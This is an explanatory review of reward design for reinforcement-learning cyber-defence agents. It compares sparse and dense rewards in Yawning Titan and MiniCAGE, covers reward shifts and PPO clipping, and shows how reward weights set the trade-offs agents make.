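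Both failures may have occurred because the agents learned to neglect ordinary hosts. Both rewards gave those hosts little weight, either in absolute terms or relative to servers. In the second half of a 100-step episode, both groups lost a little over 0.5 points per step, about the original penalty for five compromised ordinary hosts. However, the study does not report which hosts the agents lost.

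Bates and colleagues also kept the learning rate and other training settings the same throughout. These settings came from an agent that had won with the original penalties, which gives those penalties an advantage. Retuning them might have recovered much of the loss from dividing by ten.

The rewards for penalty-free steps made little difference. Agents with the bonus of 0.1 scored slightly but not significantly better against B-line. The agent receives the bonus only on steps without a penalty, so unlike a constant added to every step, it could in principle change the best behaviour. Bates and colleagues found that it did not encourage defenders to avoid scanning hosts that might be compromised. But CAGE 2's penalties depend on what the attacker controls, whether or not the defender has noticed, so a defender had nothing to gain by not scanning.

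The curiosity bonus rewarded the agent for reaching situations its own model had failed to predict. It lowered the average score and raised the standard deviation of results against B-line from 5.5 to 10.0. Earlier researchers had obtained large gains from curiosity in CAGE 1, and in CAGE 2 before its bugs were fixed. Bates and colleagues think the fixes and the automatic choice of decoys may have left less for a curious agent to discover.

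### Adding a constant to every reward

In the appendices of *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates and colleagues tested constant reward shifts on a ten-host network in Yawning Titan. Such shifts leave the best policy unchanged when episodes have a fixed length. They subtracted 1 from the clean-network reward, so the defender received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. They also added 10 to the per-host penalty, which turned it into a reward of 1 for each clean host.

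The clean-network reward trained better defenders than the per-host penalty, but the sign of the reward explains little of that difference. When the attacker moved first and the defender had no decoys, an average of 1.57 hosts were compromised per step with the per-host penalty and 1.49 with its positive version. Defenders trained with either version of the clean-network reward reached the optimum of 0.90 in all 25 runs. The average can't go below 0.90 here because the attacker succeeds on 90% of its turns before the defender can respond.

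Shifting the clean-network reward did matter in one case. When the defender moved first and had no decoys, 20 of 25 agents found the optimal policy with the shifted reward, compared with 10 with the original.

A second study tried five shifts, giving the defender 1 − c for a clean network and −c otherwise, with c between −0.5 and 1.5. At first the choice of c had a large effect. To see why, suppose that the network stays compromised forever. The return is

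−c − γc − γ²c − … = −c ÷ (1 − γ)

With the paper's γ of 0.92, this calculation gives 0 when c is 0 and −12.5 when c is 1. With a γ of 0.99, the second figure would be −100. A new value network predicts numbers near zero, so a shifted reward can make its early errors much larger.

PPO limits the size of each update by clipping gradients, which are the proposed changes to the networks' weights. In the standard software that Bates and colleagues used, the policy and value updates share one limit. If their combined size exceeds that limit, the software shrinks both by the same factor. A large error in predicting returns can therefore slow learning about which actions to take, even when the agent has good information about them.

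Bates and colleagues measured the ratio of value gradient size to policy gradient size. It was 4.3 with no shift, 9.7 with c = 1 and 14.4 with c = 1.5. If the policy gradient has a size of 1 and the shared clipping limit is also 1, clipping leaves about 23% of the policy update at a ratio of 4.3 and about 7% at a ratio of 14.4.

The formula for the compromised network is only part of the explanation. A network that stays clean forever is worth (1 − c) ÷ (1 − γ), which is 12.5 when c is 0 and zero when c is 1. By that measure, the shifted reward should be easier. But the bad states probably matter more because an untrained defender spends most of its time in them.

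Bates and colleagues then gave the policy and value networks separate limits and tuned some other settings. With these changes, nearly all agents found the optimal policy when the order of moves was fixed, whatever the shift. When there were decoys and the order varied, agents trained with a shift of c = 1.5 still averaged 4.98 compromised hosts, compared with 2.0 to 2.7 for the other shifts.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from separating the limits, because the paper gives no scores from before the change and the tuning happened at the same time. The first study also doesn't fit this explanation well, since subtracting 1 did little harm there, apparently with the standard software. The software changes also affected results with the unshifted reward. When the defender moved first without decoys, the average number of compromised hosts fell from 3.91 to 0.90. With decoys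 and a varying move order, it rose from 0.99 to 2.69. These differences are larger than those between most of the shifts.

### Choosing a reward to suit the learner

If training depends on more than the optimal policy, a designer may do better by training the agent on something other than the true objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a formal problem. For each candidate reward, an agent learns from that reward, and the designer measures how well it does on the true objective over its whole lifetime, including its early mistakes. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average score:

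r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from r, and F is the designer's score for that history. The answer depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent on a 6 × 6 grid for 75,000 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. Its score was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to the score, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 0.5 when it was neither, and 1 when it was only thirsty.

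When the agent is hungry, which is nearly all the time, this reward is 0.04 lower if it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward included such a penalty. A larger penalty was worse because the agent drank so often that it ate too little. With enough exploration and time, Q-learning would learn the value of water from the hunger score alone, but the penalty helps an agent with a limited lifetime.

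The agent's starting value estimates mattered here too. Agents did very poorly when their reward was positive for not being hungry and zero otherwise. Subtracting a constant from such a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged in this task, since the agent's life is not divided into episodes. However, the agent's estimates started near zero, so negative rewards would have made actions it had tried look worse than untried ones, encouraging it to explore. Singh and colleagues suggest that agents with only zero or positive rewards missed this extra exploration.

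In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested the idea on agents with specific limitations. In their first experiment, an agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead. When a worm was beyond that range, every action looked equally good, so the agent wandered at random. A bonus for actions it had not taken recently made it search systematically. At some planning depths, the bonus helped as much as letting the agent plan two moves further ahead. Once the agent could plan eight moves ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no other reward could improve on the designer's.

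In the second experiment, the agent could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see a worm only when it was on the same square. It also had no memory of where it had already looked. The results were:

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Designer's reward (1 per worm) | 0.0000086 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Agent that tracks where worms could be | 0.1153 |

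The agent with the designer's own reward ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far less often than an agent acting at random. It probably did badly because it planned carefully with a wrong model of the world. The best reward gave a weight of 0.989 to trying actions the agent had not taken recently and only 0.147 to eating, yet the agent with this reward ate a worm about every 13 steps.

In another experiment, the agent could not tell two squares in a dark room apart, and kept entering and leaving the room, trying to reach the other side. A penalty for places where its predictions were poor led it to walk around the room instead. This raised its score from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the room. The same kind of reward also worked in a second environment with a different obstacle.

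Sorg and colleagues tested the idea on Acrobot, a task they had not designed, in which an agent swings a two-part arm until its tip reaches a target height. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip made it learn faster at every resolution of its value estimates except the coarsest. At many resolutions, improving the reward helped more than changing the resolution did.

All these worlds are tiny, and finding a good reward required simulating many agents and scoring them on the true objective. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call results "weak mitigation" if they show only that a helpful reward exists. A designer also has to find that reward, and could have spent the computing time on training the original agent for longer. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjust the reward during the agent's lifetime, using the agent's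 own experience.

### How much data shaping can save

Mathematical results exist for some of these bonuses. Sorg and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng about an agent that receives an extra reward for actions it has rarely tried, with the bonus shrinking as it repeats an action. Kolter and Ng proved that this agent catches up with an ideal learner, which makes the best possible use of its information, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

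*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) names Gupta and colleagues (2022) among other theorists who have studied shaping through bounds on how much each state can be worth. A bound saves data when it lets the agent rule something out. If the agent has already found a route worth 5, it need not explore a state worth at most 3. A loose bound of 100 on the same state would save no data, because the agent couldn't rule the state out.

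Adamczyk and colleagues' method uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a number η, as the potential, so a designer does not need to supply one. They trained agents on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting, and tried values of η from 0 (no shaping) to 10. An η of about 2 gave the best overall results.

Their proof that learning converges covers only values of η below (1 − γ) ÷ (1 + γ), which is about 0.005 when γ is 0.99. The best setting in the experiments was roughly 400 times larger, so the proof does not guarantee convergence there. The games are still good evidence that the size of a potential affects learning speed.

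### Shaping in network defence

A network designer who uses potential-based shaping has to make the same choices. If the potential is minus the number of compromised hosts, as in the earlier example, the defender of a fifty-host network receives 0.5 per step while every host stays compromised, and nothing while the network stays clean. If the potential is the number of clean hosts, the defender receives nothing while every host stays compromised, and loses 0.5 per step while the network stays clean. The two potentials differ by a constant, so they leave the same policies optimal if the potential is zero when the episode ends, but they would give an untrained defender quite different feedback.

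Bates and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it is an open question whether designers can build a suitable potential when the defender sees only part of the network. Even a potential that the simulator computes from the true state of the hosts might not speed up learning, because a defender that cannot see an intruder may not be able to tell why its reward fell.

Shaped rewards can also fail because the agent cannot use them. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), an ordinary PPO defender scored −2,825, while one with both shaped rewards and a feature called action waiting scored −6,300. That was worse than random actions (−5,150) and barely better than doing nothing (−6,650). According to the paper, these agents could not direct their actions well enough to benefit from the shaped rewards. Agents that also had a method for targeting actions scored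 −2,773, about the same as ordinary PPO.

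## Sparse and dense rewards compared in simulated network defence

The most direct test of sparse against dense rewards in this field is a February 2026 study by Bates and colleagues, which later appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. It builds on *Less is more?*, a smaller 2025 study in which the same three researchers compared three rewards in Yawning Titan. The 2026 study added two rewards, a third order of play, a second learning algorithm and experiments in MiniCAGE. Its 50-host scores for the original three rewards match the 2025 scores to the second decimal, so it extends the earlier data rather than replicating it.

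### The five rewards

| Reward | Name in the study | What the defender receives at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-network reward | Sparse positive | +1 if no host is compromised, otherwise 0 |
| Total-loss penalty | Sparse negative | −1 if every host is compromised, otherwise 0 |
| Clean-or-lost reward | Sparse positive-negative | +1 if no host is compromised, −1 if every host is, otherwise 0 |
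| Per-host penalty | Dense negative | −1 for each compromised host |
| Per-host penalty with action costs | Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised host, −0.5 for restoring a host, −0.25 for placing a decoy |

The last reward is a simplified version of the ones that come with popular cyber gyms. Yawning Titan's reward subtracts 1 for restoring a host, 8 for adding a deceptive host and 10 for isolating a host, and it adds 0.5 for doing nothing. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for the size of these numbers and call their own version charitable.

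They trained defenders on networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 hosts, with and without decoys, and with three orders of play. In the usual order, the attacker moves first in each step, and in the second, the defender does. The third alternates between these two orders each step, so each side regularly acts twice in a row. Every combination had 25 training runs, giving 3,750 defenders for PPO alone, and each trained defender then played 1,000 test episodes. Training lasted from 500,000 steps on the smallest network to 2.5 million on the largest, and the settings were always close to the defaults of a standard software library.

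### Counting compromised hosts directly

Bates and colleagues call their direct count of compromised hosts the ground truth score. For each step, it is the larger of two counts:

score = max(hosts compromised during the step, hosts compromised at the end)

Suppose the attacker holds two hosts and takes a third, and the defender then restores one. The score for that step is 3, even though the attacker holds two hosts at both the start and the end. A defender's overall score is the average over all steps, and lower is better.

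The difference matters most for good defenders. When the attacker moves first, a defender can restore the entry host immediately after every attack. Each step then ends with a clean network, so the defender gets the full 100 points per episode from the clean-network reward. The ground truth score is 0.90, because the attacker held a host for part of 90% of the steps. Defenders trained on this reward did this, with an average reward of 100 and a score of 0.90.

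If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the same constant restoring still scores 0.90. But the attacker now moves last, so only the 10% of steps on which it idles can end clean, and the reward drops to about 10. The attacker does no better than before, and the drop comes entirely from the order in which the simulator processes the two moves.

A defender can also receive the best possible reward while failing to protect the network. When decoys were available and the attacker moved first, defenders trained on the total-loss penalty averaged a reward of 0.0, the maximum, with an average of 9.3 hosts compromised.

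The score gives every host the same weight and does not count disruption to users, so a defender that restores a machine on all 100 steps can get the best possible result even though nobody could have used that machine. The score's definition also changed between the studies. *Less is more?* describes a flat penalty of 1 for any step with a compromised host, but its scores go down to −26, so the penalty must also have depended on the number of compromised hosts.

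### Results in Yawning Titan

These are the average scores for PPO defenders that could place decoys, over all three orders of play:

| Reward | 2 hosts | 5 hosts | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 50 hosts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-or-lost reward | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 6.58 | 2.00 |
| Clean-network reward | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.87 | 9.75 | 2.69 |
| Per-host penalty with action costs | 0.85 | – | 4.03 | 8.46 | 16.06 | 6.21 |
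| Per-host penalty | 0.98 | 1.28 | 3.21 | 8.19 | 17.78 | 6.29 |
| Total-loss penalty | 1.19 | 3.59 | 7.47 | 12.43 | 26.76 | 10.29 |

The paper misprints the missing entry as 8.73 compromised hosts on a network of five. The average of 6.21 implies that it should be about 1.65.

In a network of two hosts, the choice of reward makes little difference. With ten or more hosts, defenders trained with either of the two reward functions that give a positive reward for a clean network lose far fewer hosts than defenders trained with the others. It is less clear which of those two is better, since the 95% confidence intervals around their averages overlap.

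At 50 hosts the results depend heavily on the order of play. The figures in brackets are the number of training runs, out of 25, that reached the best possible score:

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-or-lost reward | 0.90 (25) | 0.81 (24) | 18.04 |
| Clean-network reward | 0.90 (25) | 1.36 (23) | 26.98 |
| Per-host penalty with action costs | 10.05 (0) | 6.71 (0) | 31.44 |
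| Per-host penalty | 12.53 (0) | 8.42 (0) | 32.39 |
| Total-loss penalty | 22.84 (0) | 24.33 (0) | 33.10 |

The first column has the strongest evidence in either study. Every run with either of the two better sparse rewards found an optimal defence, and no run with a dense reward did.

In the hardest setting, the alternating order, the average defender lost a large part of the network whatever its reward. But the best run with each of the better sparse rewards nearly solved this setting, scoring 0.94. The best runs with the two dense rewards did not come close, scoring 27.3 and 27.7.

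When a sparse run fails, it tends to fail completely. With the defender moving first, 23 of the 25 clean-network runs scored 0 and the average was 1.36, so the other two lost about 17 hosts each. A team that trained only one defender this way could get a failed run, but it would notice as soon as it tested the result.

### Why the per-host penalty trains worse defenders

Defenders trained on the clean-network reward did much better on the ground truth score than those trained on the per-host penalty, even though the penalty is nearly the negative of that score. The penalty leaves out only hosts that the attacker takes and loses within one step.

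When the attacker moves first, restoring the entry host after every attack earns the highest possible total under both the clean-network reward and the per-host penalty, so the gap must come from training. Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards bias agents towards worse solutions, but that can't explain the gap in this case, at least if bias means that a different policy is optimal.

Part of the explanation is how often the defender receives each reward. An untrained defender earns the clean-network reward for the first few steps, and earns a little more if it happens to restore the right host in time. Each improvement makes the reward more frequent, which gives the algorithm more to learn from.

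The total-loss penalty, by contrast, becomes rarer as the defender improves, because the attacker takes the whole network less often. On a 50-host network, a defender that always keeps one host clean never receives the penalty. It gets the same reward as a perfect defender even if it loses the other 49 hosts, so this reward is poorly matched to the goal of protecting the network as well as hard to learn from.

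Neither problem applies to the per-host penalty, which gives feedback whenever the number of compromised hosts changes. Its weakness may be that it penalises small failures only lightly. At 50 hosts with the attacker moving first, the best run with each dense reward scored 1.89. A defender that gave up the first host for good and always restored the second would score 1.90. The penalty for giving up that host is one point per step, out of a possible 50, so once an algorithm has improved on much worse policies, the remaining gain may be too small to drive further search. Under the clean-network reward, giving up that host would forfeit the entire reward.

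The defenders' actions fit this account. The attacker takes a host on about 90 of every 100 steps, so when the attacker moves first, a defender that restores fewer than 90 times loses hosts faster than it restores them. Defenders trained on the two better sparse rewards restored a host on all 100 steps. Those trained with the per-host penalty averaged 88 restores, and those trained with action costs averaged 81. Both of these groups used the remaining steps for decoys, which don't improve the best possible score in this order of play.

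The size of the per-host penalty could also explain its worse results. If all 50 hosts stay compromised indefinitely, the discounted return under this penalty approaches −5,000, whereas the return under the clean-network reward can never exceed 100. Large errors in predicting returns can shrink PPO's policy updates, as happened with the shifted rewards. The per-host penalty's disadvantage also increases with network size, as does the penalty itself.

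Dividing the penalty by the number of hosts would test this, but Bates and colleagues did not try it. The indirect evidence is mixed. Penalties ten times larger did no harm in the 2023 experiments on CAGE 2, and the dense rewards also trailed on average with DQN, which has no separate policy update to shrink. But new PPO settings greatly changed some of the clean-network scores, and the study reports no such tuning for the dense rewards. Until someone tests the divided penalty, we can't say how much of the gap comes from density and how much from scale.

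### Where the clean-network reward loses

The 2025 study already contained an exception. When the defender moved first and had no decoys, the per-host penalty gave better results on every network of ten or more hosts:

| Reward | 2 hosts | 5 hosts | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 50 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-network reward | 0.90 | 1.06 | 3.91 | 6.98 | 12.68 |
| Per-host penalty | 1.22 | 1.33 | 1.76 | 2.88 | 8.30 |

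*Less is more?* attributes this to how rarely the defender can earn the reward. A step can end clean only if the attacker idles, which happens one time in ten.

The problem gets worse once the defender falls behind. The attacker adds 0.9 hosts per step on average and the defender can remove one, so even with perfect play the number of compromised hosts falls by only about one every ten steps. A defender that has let the attacker take ten hosts needs about 100 steps to clear them, which is a whole episode. An untrained defender that loses the first few steps will therefore probably earn no more reward before the episode ends. The per-host penalty is still lower for nine compromised hosts than for ten, which is useful information in this setting.

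The 2026 study's remedy, the clean-or-lost reward, is still sparse. With it, all 25 runs on the ten-host network reached the optimum of 0.90. On 50 hosts the average was 1.43, much better than the per-host penalty's 8.30. (The paper prints 14.31, but only 1.43 is consistent with its own averages.) Only 3 of the 25 runs on 50 hosts were exactly optimal, and most of the others fell slightly short.

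The extra penalty probably helps because it gives feedback in situations an untrained defender often reaches. With ten hosts, an unopposed attacker takes them all in about 11 steps, so an untrained defender incurs the penalty in most episodes and can learn to avoid it. With 50 hosts, the attacker needs about 56 steps, so the defender has fewer chances to learn from the penalty, though apparently enough.

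Without decoys, the plain clean-network reward has no clear advantage on the largest network. Averaged over the three orders of play, its defenders lost 14.8 of 50 hosts, compared with 15.1 for the per-host penalty and 14.7 for the version with action costs. Defenders trained with the clean-or-lost reward lost an average of 5.3. This suggests that a sparse reward works well if the defender can earn it often from the beginning, and that otherwise the designer has to add some other signal.

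### Reliability and worst cases

Both studies also claim that sparse rewards make training more reliable. Bates and colleagues measure how steadily a defender improves by taking the changes between successive points on the training curve and computing their interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) within a sliding window. With decoys, the range was about 0.0001 for the clean-network reward and 0.0023 for the per-host penalty.

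Those numbers are hard to compare because the measure comes from curves of average reward, and the rewards have different ranges. On a 50-host network, an episode can total anything from −5,000 to 0 under the per-host penalty but only 0 to 100 under the clean-network reward, so part of the difference would appear even if the defenders behaved equally steadily. The total-loss penalty scored better still, at 0.00009, although its defenders performed consistently badly.

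A second measure is meant to capture the spread between training runs. It is the interquartile range of (R − μ) ÷ σ, where R is each run's average reward over the last 20% of training. The paper doesn't define μ and σ. If they are the mean and standard deviation of the same 25 runs, dividing by σ removes most of that spread.

This measure doesn't consistently favour sparse rewards. With decoys in Yawning Titan, the clean-network reward and the per-host penalty both score 0.12, while the clean-or-lost reward is worse at 0.19. The number of optimal runs better supports the claim by Bates and colleagues, in their summary for ICML, that sparse rewards train defenders "far more reproducibly".

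The study measures worst cases with conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, which here is the average score in the worst 5% of a trained defender's test episodes. In Yawning Titan this average is 2.87 for the clean-network reward, 2.16 for the clean-or-lost reward and 6.60 for the per-host penalty, all close to the averages over all episodes. The measure captures bad episodes under a given policy, but it is much less informative about the chance that training produces a bad policy, as happened in the two 17-host failures.

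Some of the printed statistics are also impossible. For the reward with action costs, one 95% confidence interval ends at 5.29, below its own mean of 5.65. In another case, the worst 5% of episodes average better than all episodes together. The means and the counts of optimal runs are safer to rely on than the intervals.

### The smaller gain in MiniCAGE

Because the attacker in MiniCAGE always keeps one user machine, the rewards needed new definitions. The clean-network reward paid +1 if no hosts were compromised and the attacker was still in the user subnet. The total-loss penalty became −1 whenever the attacker disrupted the operational server, and the clean-or-lost reward combined the two. Bates and colleagues compared these with the standard CAGE 2 reward, using only the B-line attacker. The results for PPO were:

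| Reward | Compromised hosts | Worst 5% of episodes | Server disruptions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-network reward | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Clean-or-lost reward | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |
| Server-disruption penalty | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |

The best sparse reward reduces the average number of compromised hosts by about 9%. By a rough calculation from the printed intervals, this difference is barely significant at the usual threshold. The best-case scores of about 0.97 suggest that the count includes one machine the attacker can never lose. If so, the improvement is proportionally larger, because the avoidable part of the count falls from about 0.4 hosts to 0.3.

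In the worst 5% of episodes, however, defenders with the sparse clean-network reward lost about one more host than those with the standard reward, and the attacker disrupted the operational server, the machine that must keep running, about nine times as often. Bates and colleagues suspect that these defenders hadn't explored enough and that better training settings might fix this, but they didn't test it.

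The disruption figures are hard to reconcile with the scores. The standard CAGE 2 reward deducts 10 points per disruption, so the clean-network group's 0.25 extra disruptions per episode should lower its score by 2.5 points. Yet when Bates and colleagues scored the defenders by that reward, the clean-network group was 0.38 points per step behind the standard group, or 38 points per episode. The clean-or-lost group had many more disruptions but almost matched the standard group's score. It is therefore uncertain which of the two sparse rewards protected the server better, though both sets of figures indicate that the standard reward protected it better than the clean-network reward.

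According to the ICML summary, the advantage of sparse rewards grows with the size and realism of the environment. The Yawning Titan results support the claim about size. But the advantage is much smaller in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two simulators, than on Yawning Titan's ten-host network, where the clean-network reward scored 0.63 and the per-host penalty 3.21.

*SoK* (2026), a paper on the pitfalls of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, counts 53 defensive actions in MiniCAGE. That supports Emerson and colleagues' description of the simulator over Bates and colleagues', so the result may not carry over to the original CAGE 2, which has 145 actions.

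### Limits and independent evidence

Bates and colleagues limit their conclusion to sparse rewards that match the defender's goal and that the defender encounters often during training. They leave testing how far the approach scales in real networks to future work. Frequent rewards could be hard to achieve there. In a company with thousands of laptops, at least one may be infected on any given day, and a reward for a completely clean network would then almost always be zero. The designer would have to decide which infections to tolerate, as Bates and colleagues did for the attacker's starting machine in MiniCAGE.

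Their advice on evaluation depends less on the choice of reward. They want researchers to judge defenders on reliability and worst cases as well as average reward, and to count what happens within a step. Varying the order of play should also become routine, since a defender trained with a fixed order may depend on timing that real attackers would not follow.

No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison. Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse rewards for network defence, but their paper shares authors with the two studies. The closest outside work is *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025), by Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation and the US National Security Agency. They trained defenders with rewards given only at the end of an episode and tested them on simulated networks of 200 hosts. They didn't explore dense rewards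 extensively, so their results show that sparse rewards can work on a larger network, but not that they work better than dense ones.

The training setup also made learning easier for their defenders. Tasks started easy and became harder as the defender's scores rose, so the defender could still earn a sparse reward. The software ruled out actions that made no sense in the current state, and it replaced commands for individual machines with general ones such as "isolate the host that the intrusion detector flagged". Without those general commands, a defender on a 200-host network would have about 3,000 possible actions.

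One of their rewards combines a goal that the defender either meets or misses with a penalty measure x, such as the share of unnecessary actions:

reward = 1 ÷ (2e^(x²)), plus 0.5 if the defender met the goal

A defender with no penalties gets 1 if it meets the goal and 0.5 if it misses. When x is 1, these rewards fall to about 0.68 and 0.18. A defender that meets the goal never gets less than 0.5, however large x becomes, and 0.5 is the most it can get otherwise, so avoiding penalties cannot make up for missing the goal. This lets Molina-Markham and colleagues include disruption to users in a sparse reward without deciding how many disruptions are as bad as one successful attack. They still have to decide how to weigh different kinds of disruption against each other within x.

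## How the weights in a reward decide what the agent sacrifices

Most cyber gyms make such comparisons directly, by putting a weight on everything the designer cares about and adding up the results. The documentation of C-CyberBattleSim, a gym in which the agent earns points for taking over machines, gives the general form:

reward = sum of (weight × bonus) − sum of (weight × penalty)

The bonuses include owning a machine and collecting data, and the penalties include running into a firewall.

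The ratio between two weights determines how much of one outcome the agent will trade for another. Suppose that restoring a machine carries a penalty of 1 and that a compromised machine carries a penalty of 0.1 per step. Leaving aside what the attacker might do next, a restore then increases total reward only if the machine would otherwise have stayed compromised for more than ten steps. Training acts on this ratio even if the designer chose the two numbers separately and never compared them. Hicks and colleagues point out that this can make very different events equivalent, such as restoring a user's machine and restoring an operational server.

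### The exchange rates in CAGE 2

Both of those restores cost exactly 1 under the standard CAGE 2 reward. Bates and colleagues criticise several of its prices, which are easier to compare in a common unit:

| Event | Cost | Equivalent number of steps with one compromised user machine |
|---|---|---|
| User machine or ordinary operational host compromised for one step | 0.1 | 1 |
| Enterprise server compromised for one step | 1 | 10 |
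| Operational server compromised for one step | 1 | 10 |
| Restoring any machine | 1 | 10 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 | 100 |

In the last row, stopping the factory's main server once carries the same penalty as leaving a single user machine compromised for a whole 100-step episode. The penalty is 1 for a restore and 10 for a disruption, so a restore whose only benefit is to prevent a disruption is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of one by more than 10 percentage points. Most factory managers would interrupt one laptop to remove a 9% chance of a stoppage, but under these weights doing so lowers the expected reward.

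Bates and colleagues also object that machines with the same penalty differ in how useful they are to an attacker. An ordinary operational host carries a penalty of 0.1, the same as a user machine, although it is much closer to the operational server. The equal penalties have a limited effect on the best policy because the return includes later penalties. An agent that plans far enough ahead will still protect a machine that leads to the server, however small the immediate penalty. But it can learn to do this only by training against an attacker that uses that route.

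The price of a restore does affect the best policy, and the trained defenders' behaviour fits it. These are averages per episode in MiniCAGE:

| | Clean-network reward | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restores of user machines | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Restores of enterprise hosts | 3.0 | 57.4 |
| Restores of the operational server | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Root access gained on user machines | 20.6 | 4.2 |
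| Root access gained on enterprise hosts | 1.3 | 21.8 |
| Root access gained on the operational server | 0.3 | 8.1 |

Defenders trained on the standard reward made 57 of their 86 restores on enterprise hosts, where a restore avoids enough penalty in one step to offset its own. Those trained on the clean-network reward made 63 of their 66 restores on user machines and mostly confined the attacker to those machines.

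Bates and colleagues suggest that giving up the enterprise hosts might be the best way to protect the operational server above all else, because it keeps the attacker stuck near its target. They consider this untenable for a real network, and the standard reward probably doesn't favour it either. If the attacker holds an enterprise server for one step before the defender restores it, the defender loses 2 points, compared with 1.1 for a user machine. When both groups were scored on the standard reward, the clean-network group had a median of −0.97 per step, and the group trained on the standard reward had −1.09. The standard group did better only on the mean, which includes the rare, heavily penalised disruptions.

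The standard group was probably far from any optimum. It lost about 99 points per episode, 86 of them from restoring machines. In the 2023 experiments on the debugged CAGE 2, defenders with the same penalties lost only 16 points against the same attacker, so they can't have restored machines more than 16 times. Those defenders had trained for about three times as many episodes and used a competition-winning design. Poor training must therefore explain much of how often the 2026 defenders restored machines, though the exchange rates may explain which machines they restored.

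The clean-network reward also sets trade-offs. It has no term for restoring a machine, so the agent loses no reward when a restore interrupts a user. Bates and colleagues describe its defenders as sparing with restores. These defenders did restore less often than the standard group, but they still interrupted somebody's machine on two of every three steps.

### Free intrusions in Yawning Titan

Yawning Titan's own reward deducts points for some actions, such as 1 point for a restore, and gives a half-point bonus for doing nothing. Bates and colleagues also list a penalty of 1 point per compromised node, which applies only when the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. On a 50-node network, the first 15 compromised nodes therefore bring no penalty. Once a sixteenth is compromised, the agent loses 16 points per step, because the penalty then applies to every compromised node.

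To see what this favours, take the attacker from the experiments, which moves first and attacks on 90% of its turns. Without discounting, three simple policies would earn the following over 100 steps:

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Restore after every attack, otherwise wait | −85 |
| Wait until 15 nodes fall, then restore after every attack | −62.5 |
| Isolate the entry node on the first step, then wait | +39.5 |

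For each node it gives up, the second policy avoids a restore and earns half a point for waiting, so giving up 15 nodes is worth 22.5 points. The third policy receives the penalty of 10 for isolating a node, then regains those points within 20 steps of doing nothing. The penalty applies only to the act of isolating, so a long outage is penalized no more than a short one.

These totals use only the listed terms. Bates and colleagues note that the full reward has additional terms and conditions, which could change the ranking. Their own dense rewards have no threshold, and the penalty for a restore is at most half the penalty for one step with a compromised host, so the agent doesn't benefit from tolerating intruders in the same way. The rewards people use in practice may therefore distort behaviour more than the ones in the experiments.

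The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) publishes the simulator's code. In *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards*, the standard reward is the default, and the separate rewards for losing and for surviving to the last step are both 0. If a loss ends the episode, a defender in trouble can gain by losing quickly. Suppose the attacker holds 40 of 50 nodes with 50 steps left, and the defender loses once every node falls. Under the listed terms, fighting on would lower the defender's total reward by about 1,900 points, since it can remove intruders only slightly faster than they arrive. Letting the attacker take the last ten nodes would lower it by about 500, because the penalties would stop when the episode ended.

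Another environment in the same software uses different penalties. According to Dstl's *yawning_titan.envs.specific.nsa_node_def*, the penalty is 10 for isolating a node, 5 for patching one and 0 for doing nothing. Isolation is therefore penalised twice as heavily as patching, whereas in the main environment it is penalised ten times as heavily as a restore. Users can also switch to a minimal reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no penalties for individual actions.

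### Checking the weights before training

A designer can find many of these errors with arithmetic. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, which sets out eight checks and applies them to published rewards for self-driving cars. One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that either completes its trip or crashes. The indifference point is the crash probability p at which the reward makes the two equally good:

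p × (return from a crash) + (1 − p) × (return from a completed trip) = return from staying parked

Suppose a completed trip is worth 10, a crash −40 and staying parked 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the crash probability p is 0.2, so the reward favours driving even if almost one trip in five ends in a crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long, that is a crash about every 50 kilometres. Knox and colleagues converted the rewards' indifference points into distances like this and compared them with estimates for human drivers. Even the most cautious reward they could test favoured driving at a crash rate far above their estimate for drunk teenagers.

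The 10% figure for CAGE 2 is an indifference point of the same kind. People can judge such a figure without knowing anything about reinforcement learning, so asking about it is more useful than asking whether the penalty for a disruption should be 10 or 20. The test also doesn't require a trained agent, but someone has to think of the right pair of outcomes, and a designer who never thought about the 15 free intrusions might not think to test for them.

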